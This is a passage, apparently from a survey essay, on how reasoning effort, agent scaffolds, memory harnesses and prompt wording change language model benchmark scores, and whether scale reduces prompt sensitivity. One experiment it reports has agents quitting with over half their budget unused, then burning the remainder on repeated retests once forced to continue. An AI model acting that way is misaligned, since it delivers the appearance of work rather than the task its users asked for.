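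### Choosing how much a model reasons

Many developers now let users turn reasoning off or choose a level of effort. The effect of this setting can be very large, but it varies widely between models and tasks. The table adds results from *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which counts how many mazes a model solves, and *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
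|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (Preet and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Multiple choice (Preet and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Mazes (*From Pixels to BFS*) | GPT-5.4 | 12 solved | 85 solved |
| Mazes (*From Pixels to BFS*) | GPT-5.5 | 15 solved | 92 solved |
| Mazes (*From Pixels to BFS*) | Claude Sonnet | 6 solved | 2 solved |
| Characters, one example (*SyntaxBench*) | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.9% | 81.9% |

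Going from some reasoning to more usually matters less than going from none to some. When Preet and colleagues raised the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the scores of four models rose by 0.5 to 2.1 points. At the higher limit, the models used only 7% to 20% of their allowance, so the limit rarely constrained them.

Extra effort may even lower a model's score. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 113 programming tasks. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from high effort to the next level up, it gained seven tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85. That drop could easily be chance, but the result shows no sign of a benefit. GLM-5.2, by contrast, gained 18 tasks and lost eight from high to maximum effort.

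More reasoning doesn't necessarily make the wording matter less. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of equivalent logic problems. On the largest problems, the model scored 64.5% on the original version and 53.0% on the equivalent one at low reasoning effort. At high effort it scored 94.0% and 65.0%, so the gap grew from 11.5 points to 29.

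Researchers cannot always turn reasoning off. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that prevents it. Further training can also partly reactivate a model's thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen3 models that developers had trained with the thinking mode off, and found that much of their improvement came from this reactivation. A "reasoning off" baseline is therefore reliable only if someone has checked that the model wasn't reasoning.

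### Is a reasoning setting part of the prompt?

If the prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, some reasoning settings are part of it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) shows that the setting in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a line of text that begins "Reasoning Effort: 75" and explains that the scale runs from 1 to 100. Qwen3 switches modes through a few tokens in the template around the user's message. But a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, like the one Preet and colleagues set, need not appear in the text. It would be odd if whether a reasoning setting counts as part of the prompt depended on which of these methods a developer chose.

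The same prompt can also act as a setting for one model and an ordinary request for another. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tried DeepSeek V4's maximum-effort prompt on several reasoning models. They typically reasoned only 10–15% longer, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Such a prompt presumably has a strong effect only on a model that has learned to respond to it.

If the reasoning setting counts as part of the prompt, these results support the idea that a default prompt can badly underestimate a strong model. GPT-5.4 scored 61.2% on the ten multiple-choice sets with reasoning off, below Llama 4 Maverick's 63.6%. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score to 73.9%, the highest of the 18 combinations of model and setting that answered all the questions. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained only a sixth as much from the same change, so how much a default prompt underestimates a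 model depends on more than the model's strength.

The alternative is to treat each combination of model and setting as a separate system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports its results this way, with two model sizes at three levels of effort. The prompting gain is then the difference between two prompts at the same level. In the ReasonLab comparison, that gain was about four points without reasoning and roughly zero with it. The reasoning setting is then treated as a way of using more computation, like self-consistency.

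The second approach is better for testing whether larger models gain more from better wording. Otherwise, one model's gain might come from its instructions and another's from hundreds of extra tokens of reasoning per question. What we call the setting hardly matters for estimating the most a model can do. Either way, the evaluator has to try several levels of effort as well as several prompts, because the highest level may not give the best score.

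## Instructions and scaffolds for agents

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens. In symbols, if cₜ is the text in front of the model at step t, then

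aₜ = M(cₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ,

where M is the model, aₜ is its action, and oₜ is what the tools, E, return.

One task can therefore involve dozens of prompts. At any step, the scaffold can add instructions, drop old text, offer different tools or call the same model in another role, without changing the model's parameters. This offers far more ways to elicit a model's abilities than rewording a single question, but it also makes the effect of wording harder to isolate.

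The scaffolds that Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared show how much the loop can vary:

- **ReAct**, the baseline, has the model plan and act in alternation within one conversation.
- **Planner-actor-rater** gives one model three roles. As planner it lists the next steps and may not use tools or answer. As actor it follows the list with tools and must not repeat actions that failed. As rater it accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
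- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write one detailed plan without tools, then start afresh with the plan and carry it out. It has no review step.

A simple calculation shows when a review step should help. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and the reviewer rejects wrong answers with probability d and right ones with probability f. If a rejection leads to one new attempt, just as reliable as the first, the final chance of success is

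p′ = p + p(1 − p)(d − f).

A reviewer that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises a 50% success rate to 65%, but a 90% rate only to about 95%. A reviewer that rejects right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing. Because the same model does the reviewing, a stronger model probably has a larger gap between these two rejection rates, but once its success rate is above 50%, having fewer mistakes to catch reduces the gain. Stronger models could therefore gain more or less from review, depending on which effect is larger.

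### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace tested three tiers of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. With every scaffold, each model made three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2.

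Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. One prediction was that Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than the two lower Claude tiers, because elicitation should matter less for a more capable model.

In 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds, Anthropic's service returned an unexpected error when the agent tried to fetch a web page, and the attempt ended. The table gives accuracy without those attempts, and the last column shows the gap when they count as failures.

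| Level and model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap in points | Gap, faults as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 25 | 23 |
| 1, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 13 | 7 |
| 1, Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 3 | 13 |
| 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 1, GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 4 | 4 |
| 2, Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
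| 2, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| 2, Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| 2, GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus at Level 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 36. It falls to 14 if the faulty attempts are counted as failures instead of being excluded. 14 is probably too low, since some of those attempts would have succeeded without the fault. But 28 is too high if the fault mostly affected difficult questions, because excluding them inflates the structured scaffolds' scores.

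The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is also an awkward measure. It can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. Starace treats GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 as borderline evidence of an effect because its confidence interval excludes zero, but none of the three pairwise comparisons between scaffolds shows a clear difference for that model. The measure also doesn't distinguish gains from losses. Haiku's 25-point gap at Level 1 comes from a scaffold that halved its score, and neither structured scaffold clearly improved on ReAct there.

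Starace made two more predictions about particular scaffolds. The first was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it did so for the Claude models, but its small advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The second was that planner-then-executor would do especially well on questions with documents attached. It did not, although there were only 16 such questions.

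### Whether stronger models gained more

Starace concludes that the prediction about stronger models was in the wrong direction, because the most capable Claude model gained the most from the structured scaffolds at the harder level. The main statistical test was an interaction test, which a fair comparison needs. Letting each scaffold's effect vary by model greatly improved the fit to the data (χ² = 122 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

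That result shows that the scaffolds' effects differ between models, but the differences could be unrelated to model strength. The fitted effects in this table are more informative. They are each scaffold's gain over ReAct in log-odds, pooled over both levels and calculated from the published coefficients. "PAR" is planner-actor-rater and "PTE" is planner-then-executor.

| Model | PAR, faults excluded | PTE, faults excluded | PAR, faults as failures | PTE, faults as failures |
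|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | −0.84 | 0.39 | −0.90 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Opus gains the most only when the faulty attempts are left out, and even then its lead over Sonnet is well within the margin of error. When those attempts count as failures, Opus gains almost nothing from planner-then-executor and Gemini gains by far the most. GPT-5.5, which had the highest ReAct score at Level 2, gains little from planner-actor-rater whether the faulty attempts are left out or counted as failures.

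The original prediction compared groups of models, and the group averages went the way Starace expected. At Level 2, the average gap was 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for Haiku and Sonnet. At Level 1, it was 4 and 19. If the faulty attempts are counted as failures, the averages are 12 and 15 at Level 2, and 7 and 15 at Level 1. The rejection therefore depends mostly on Opus. Five models from three companies are too few to settle the question.

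The three Claude tiers give a closer comparison, though Anthropic doesn't say how they differ in size. With the faulty attempts excluded, the gap shrinks as the tier rises at Level 1 (25, 13 and 3 points) but not at Level 2 (26, 22 and 28). Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks, or that strong models may have had too little room to improve on the easy questions. The data can't settle which is right, but they give some support to the second explanation. Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all peaked between 83% and 85% at Level 1, which suggests a practical ceiling near there, and Opus had already reached 83% with ReAct.

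### Different tools in the baseline

The biggest problem for the headline result is that ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop. Only the comparison between the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem.

That comparison reverses the pattern among the Claude models. At Level 2, the two structured scaffolds, which use the same tools but arrange the roles differently, differed by 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the strongest. Much of Opus's 28-point gap may therefore come from having web search instead of a browser. Outside the Claude family, planner-then-executor beat planner-actor-rater by 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5, and only Gemini's difference is clearly more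 than chance.

Haiku may do badly with planner-then-executor because it has to follow a plan it wrote before looking anything up, with no rater to correct it. In planner-actor-rater, it can revise the plan after a rejection. This explanation would fit the finding in *Strategy-Induct* that small models tend to write poor instructions, but Starace did not test it. One test would be to give Haiku a plan written by Opus.

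The structured scaffolds did better than ReAct while using less text. At Level 2, the models averaged 4,800 tokens and 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 3,100 tokens and 9 calls with planner-actor-rater, and 2,900 tokens and 6 calls with planner-then-executor. The difference in tool calls may be because one search can replace several steps in a browser. When a tool call failed, the models still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor.

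Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control costs. A planning step gets a model to think before acting, which a reasoning model does anyway, so the gains might shrink with reasoning on, as the gains from step-by-step instructions did. Starace also worked alone, as an independent researcher, and used a benchmark whose answers are public.

### Scaffolds that change several things at once

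Larger gaps appear in comparisons that do not hold tools and computation constant. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in a deliberately simple scaffold with two command-line tools, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

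Pimpale and colleagues explain that the top scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more computation, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. Those 29 points are therefore not a gain from prompting. The gap also varies by benchmark. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best on SWE-Bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They attribute the smaller gap on Cybench to developers having put less effort into it.

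Improving the scaffold has sometimes helped much less. In 2024, evaluators ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, ranging from programming to web research. The original model, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 5% of them in a basic scaffold. After OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, it succeeded on 30% in the same kind of scaffold. Better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step raised this to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

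GPT-4's further training thus added about three times as many points as the work on its scaffold. The evaluators had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, so its 5% score was probably too low. Two popular open-source scaffolds, though more elaborate than the basic one, did noticeably worse.

### Memory and ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold currently matters more than the reasoning setting. The benchmark puts an agent in simple grid games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

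ARC Prize runs models in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores and approximate total costs.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
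|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing in the adapter. With effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An evaluator who tried every reasoning setting in the Standard harness would have concluded that the model could score no higher than 63%.

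TNW reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games the model solved in both scaffolds, so the gain did not come from a larger token budget. A model that loses its earlier reasoning presumably has to work out the same things again. Retaining that reasoning changes the prompt in the broadest sense, because it is part of the text the model receives, but nobody had to write a better instruction.

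Newer models show the same effect. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness, 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra trailed it by about 11 points in that harness, but would appear to lead by about 19 points if its adapter score were compared with Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score.

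The gain from retained reasoning seems to rise and then fall across OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes enabling retained reasoning and condensed conversations for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's standard scores were 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so tripling them would add about 16 or 27 points. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30, the most possible from its starting score of 70.3%. A benefit of constant strength would produce the same rise and fall as scores approached the ceiling, so these results don't show that stronger models use memory better.

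A different scaffold can also bring an older model close to that ceiling. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which explains some of the 82-point rise but probably not all of it. Their 99% for Claude combines two models, with Fable 5 replaying the games on which Opus 4.8 had done poorly.

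### Changing only the instructions

None of these comparisons shows what better wording does for an agent when its tools and memory stay the same. An experiment from June 2026 comes closer. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out the hidden preferences of an AI judge of poetry. Claude wrote instructions for a smaller model that produced the poems, used a fixed budget to get the judge's ratings, and revised the instructions based on them.

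The agent got better results at every budget, without obtaining more ratings, when the prompt said that near-perfect scores were possible and gave general advice on how to search. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, adding only the statement about near-perfect scores raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale. Part of the effect probably came from extra thinking, since at the largest budget Opus used about 1.3 times as many tokens with the longer prompt. An instruction can change how long an agent works, so the effect of its wording is hard to separate from the effect of more computation.

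Scores roughly doubled from the original when the scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy of the same model each time it submitted an answer. The new copy received a summary and the earlier results. Ordering the agent to keep working was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent said it had run out of useful ideas, and on average these runs had more than half of the budget left. When the scaffold refused to finish until the agent had used 95% of the budget, the agent used up the remainder by retesting old instructions on large batches of poems.

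These results show that the default instructions can hold back even a strong agent, but the experiment had no weak agents for comparison. The most effective sentence also included the fact that a near-perfect score was achievable, which the agent could not have known at the start. On a real research problem, the person writing the prompt usually doesn't know whether such a score is achievable.

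## Whether scale or better prompting reduces variance

The second part of the broad claim is that results vary less as models grow or as prompts improve. Researchers use "variance" for at least four different things:

- The spread across wordings, or prompt sensitivity, is how much a score changes when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning.
- The spread across runs is how much the score changes when the same model answers the same prompt again. It comes from randomness in the model's choice of words.
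- Sampling error is how much the score would change with a different set of questions of the same kind.
- The spread across benchmarks is how much one model's scores differ from test to test.

The claim is mainly about the spread in scores across wordings, but the other kinds of variance easily get mixed into it. Suppose ten wordings, each run once, give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, while repeated runs of a single wording have a standard deviation of 2. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation due to wording is only √(3² − 2²) ≈ 2.2 points.

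A small test can inflate the spread even more. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* tried 60 opening messages, some with lines such as "This will be fun!", on the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions of GSM8K. When Mistral 7B also had to reason step by step, the standard deviation of its scores across the 60 messages fell from 6.6 points on 10 questions to 4.5 on 25, 2.5 on 50 and 1.8 on 100. If each message only changed a few answers at random, the spread would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, from 6.6 to 2.1. The figures are therefore little evidence that some messages were better than others overall.

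Rewording a prompt can also change many answers without changing the total score, as Meincke and colleagues found when they ordered GPT-4o to answer instead of asking politely. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of the spread on individual questions cancels out in the total score. On average 54% did, with a range from 15% on one dataset to over 70% on others. Studies that measure the spread question by question will therefore tend to report larger figures than those that compare total scores.

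### Why the spread shrinks near the ceiling

Some of the decline in variance is automatic. With n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a model at 60% accuracy and 1.0 point for a model at 95%. The stronger model's score is more precise simply because nearly all its answers are right.

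Like prompting gains, the spread across wordings shrinks near the floor or the ceiling, because the same shift in log-odds changes a score less there. For small shifts, the change in points is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a proportion. This product is 0.24 at 60% and 0.05 at 95%.

A model whose score rises from 10% to 40% should vary by more percentage points across prompts, even if it is no more sensitive to wording than before. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the score, gives a rough baseline for telling these automatic changes from real changes in sensitivity.

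### Evidence that larger models are steadier

The broadest evidence comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who tested 50 open models from six families. They measured how groups of words jointly influence an answer, and how that influence changes with the format of the prompt. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. The interaction between the two words is

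I = v(both) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where v is the model's log-odds of giving the right answer when it can see only the words in brackets. Larger groups of words follow the same pattern. If a new format changes an interaction from I to I′, its sensitivity is the difference between them divided by the average of their absolute sizes. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction changes sign.

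In one of their questions, a model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so its sensitivity was 2.

Within each series of models, average sensitivity fell as parameter count rose. A ceiling on accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because the measure uses relative changes in log-odds. Qin and colleagues found the same trend when they paraphrased and reordered instructions for open-ended tasks.

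But even the steadiest model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had an average sensitivity of 1.27 on this scale from 0 to 2, while the least steady, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, averaged 1.75. Scale mostly steadied interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. The measure also differs from the spread in scores, since 60% to 80% of the important interactions in the models examined changed substantially even when the final answer stayed the same. Still, models with lower sensitivity tended to give more consistent answers.

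Sadrieh measured the spread in scores directly, using four models that he had trained further on instructions. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The average gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.287 for the small models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters) and 0.217 for the large ones (both 8 billion).

That average combines opposite trends, since the gap shrank with model size in Llama and grew in Qwen. Sadrieh suspects that a detail of the training made the larger Qwen behave oddly and advises caution about its results. He also trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small add-on to the large ones, so the study can't isolate the effect of scale.

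The marking method also affected the gap between the best and worst prompts, which shrank for all four models when a program instead picked the listed answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This method doesn't take into account how the model would phrase its own answer, which rewording the prompt can change.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) also describes earlier work in which larger models were comparatively robust to small changes in prompts.

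### Evidence that larger models are no steadier

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, studied requests like those users type, such as asking for a story about a curious five-year-old. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then checked and corrected them by hand. Another model judged how often the answers beat reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, with the best and worst wordings picked separately for each request.

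| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 |

The standard deviation rises from the smallest model to the largest in both families, and Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up improves average performance without making models more robust. But all five models have low averages, and when averages are low, the standard deviation tends to rise with them. If rewording shifted every model's log-odds equally, the standard deviation would grow roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), which means by about 32% from Llama 7B to 70B and by about 65% from Gemma 2B to 7B. The actual rises were 17% and 62%. By this rough measure, the larger Llama was slightly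 more robust than the smaller one, and the two Gemma models were about equally robust.

The baseline is uncertain. If the judge's verdicts were nearly all-or-nothing, the standard deviation would be closer to proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), and the predicted rises would be only 15% and 29%. Llama's rise would then be about as expected, while Gemma's would be a real increase in sensitivity. Neither calculation shows a consistent benefit from scale.

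Formatting can matter as much as phrasing. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. They used 48 formats, combining four ways of labelling the options (such as A or 1), four kinds of punctuation after the label, and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options, so a preference for a particular position could not explain differences between formats. These are the results for three pairs of models on one of the tests.

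| Model | Average | Lowest to highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 72.7% to 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 78.9% to 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4% | 32.3% to 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 41.8% to 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7% | 57.2% to 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1% | 67.6% to 71.8% | 4.2 |

The range fell with size in Qwen, rose in Gemma and stayed the same between the two tiers of GPT-5.2. Ceiling effects explain little of this pattern. If the format had shifted the log-odds of a correct answer equally in the smaller and larger models, the larger ones would have had ranges of about 8.1, 4.3 and 3.7 points, respectively. However, the smaller Gemma may have been guessing on many questions, in which case the format would have had less effect on its score.

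Part of the sensitivity comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it, and more parameters might not remove it. Some tokenizers join a bracket to the letter after it, so that "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")" and the letter is not a separate piece. Some models did noticeably worse with formats that caused this. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, had the least variation in scores of the seven models in the main experiment.

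In an earlier experiment, the research group EleutherAI looked for evidence that larger models can handle a wider variety of prompts. Models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, given various few-shot prompts.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 51.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 69.4% | 8.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 67.4% | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0% | 5.2 |
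| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5% | 6.8 |

The spread was generally larger for the more accurate models. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model here, had the smallest spread, but its 52% accuracy on a two-way choice is close to guessing. Babbage and Curie are a fairer comparison, and their spreads hardly differ even though Curie is larger.

There was also almost no agreement between models on which prompts were best. Cao and colleagues similarly found that only 2% of the worst wordings for one Llama 2 model were also the worst for the other two, and that agreement between model families was even weaker. A single fixed prompt may therefore work well for one model and poorly for another, even when both are equally sensitive to wording.

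Newer models are still sensitive to prompt changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing individual words or adding context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of open models, although padding the prompt affected it less.

Another experiment in 2026 looked at tests of misaligned behaviour, which measure a tendency instead of an ability. The researchers reworded prompts in 26 ways and gave them to 14 models, scoring honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had expected rewording to affect more capable models less, but found no clear relationship between capability and sensitivity to wording.

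These researchers also repeated each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times to separate the effect of wording from randomness between runs. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repetition did. One variation, presenting a situation as hypothetical, did fit their prediction by increasing sycophancy less in more capable models, but a few weak Llama models produced most of that trend. With only two or three original prompts per test and many scores near 0 or 1, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of scale.

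Different tests alone do not explain the conflict between these studies, since Rosenthal and colleagues found opposite trends in Qwen and Gemma using the same questions and the same 48 formats. Scale may reduce sensitivity in some model families, but the evidence does not support a general rule.

### Two versions of the claim about structured prompts

Aali and colleagues tested whether better prompting reduces variance, but their claims changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the early version, they reported that scores varied more across benchmarks without structured prompting, and that chain of thought made models less sensitive to prompt design. They dropped both claims from the abstract of the revised version, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, but kept the one about chain of thought in the results section.

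The spread across benchmarks was a poor measure of stability. Calculated from the published scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's standard deviation across the seven benchmarks falls from 22.6 points with the default prompt to 18.8 with the reasoning template. Most of the drop comes from MedCalc-Bench, the hardest test, where the template helped Claude most, raising its score from 21.0% to 35.3%. Without that test, the standard deviation hardly changes, from 12.8 to 12.3.

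Their claim about chain of thought rests mainly on averages over all models and benchmarks. The structured template averaged 61.4% without reasoning and 66.2% with it, while the optimised prompts averaged 66.3%. Once the models reasoned, further changes to the prompt seemed to make no difference.

But an average can stay the same while individual scores change a lot. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with the reasoning template, 64.7% with the default prompt, and only 56.5% with MIPROv2's optimised prompt, which also asked for reasoning. On GPQA, GPT-4o fell from 52.5% to 47.8% with MIPROv2, while Qwen3 4B rose from 50.0% to 52.2%. Some of these smaller changes may be due to chance, but Llama's 12-point drop from the reasoning template is far too large for that.

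MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, although it is meant for use with at least 200 examples, so it may have picked a bad prompt for Llama. Even so, the result shows that a model can remain very sensitive to the rest of the prompt after being asked to reason.

The models' rankings did not become steadier either. Aali and colleagues found that the standard deviation of rank across benchmarks rose for all six models when each had its best prompt. For Qwen3 4B, the increase reflected an improvement. It was last on every benchmark with the default prompt, so its rank had a standard deviation of 0. With its best prompts it overtook other models on some benchmarks, and the standard deviation rose to 1.46.

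Aali and colleagues tested prompt sensitivity directly on MedCalc-Bench, using matched sets of three prompts without reasoning and three with it. The standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 3.5 points without reasoning to 1.0 with it for Qwen3 4B, and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o. Unlike the averages, these figures measure each model's spread across prompts.

The spread may have been lower with reasoning, however, because all three reasoning prompts use a structured template, or just because they don't include HELM's default prompt, which scored poorly. The default was one of the three prompts without reasoning. It lacks the template and gave Qwen3 4B only 4.7%, while the published average and standard deviation imply that the other two prompts, which were optimised, each scored about 11%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 18.8% for the default and about 20.5% for each of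 the others. Nearly all the spread without reasoning therefore comes from the default prompt.

### Chain of thought can increase the spread

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* found that chain of thought had the opposite effect. It tested its 60 opening messages on three models, with and without a request to reason. The table shows the results for 100 GSM8K questions. The last column gives the increase that the factor p(1 − p) predicts.

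| Model | Without reasoning: average and standard deviation | With reasoning: average and standard deviation | Increase in standard deviation | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5%, 0.7 | 40.3%, 1.8 | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.1%, 0.3 | 45.4%, 1.6 | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.3%, 0.5 | 66.2%, 1.8 | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |

The paper describes the difference as an order of magnitude, but its scores show increases of 2.5 to 5 times. Moving away from the floor explains the whole increase for Mistral but much less of it for Llama 2 70B. The rest may occur because a longer chain of reasoning gives a small change in the prompt more chances to alter the answer. With reasoning, the three models had almost the same standard deviation, so this experiment gives no evidence that the larger models varied less.

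Chain of thought can raise or lower the spread, depending on where the scores start and which prompts are compared. Solved examples have a more consistent effect. Qin and colleagues found that they reduced their measure of sensitivity in every model tested, and that the first example usually accounted for most of the reduction. A single example may be enough to show the model which parts of the prompt matter. Cao and colleagues found that most existing methods did little to improve performance on the worst wordings, but that a method based on voting made performance more stable.

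### More precise instructions

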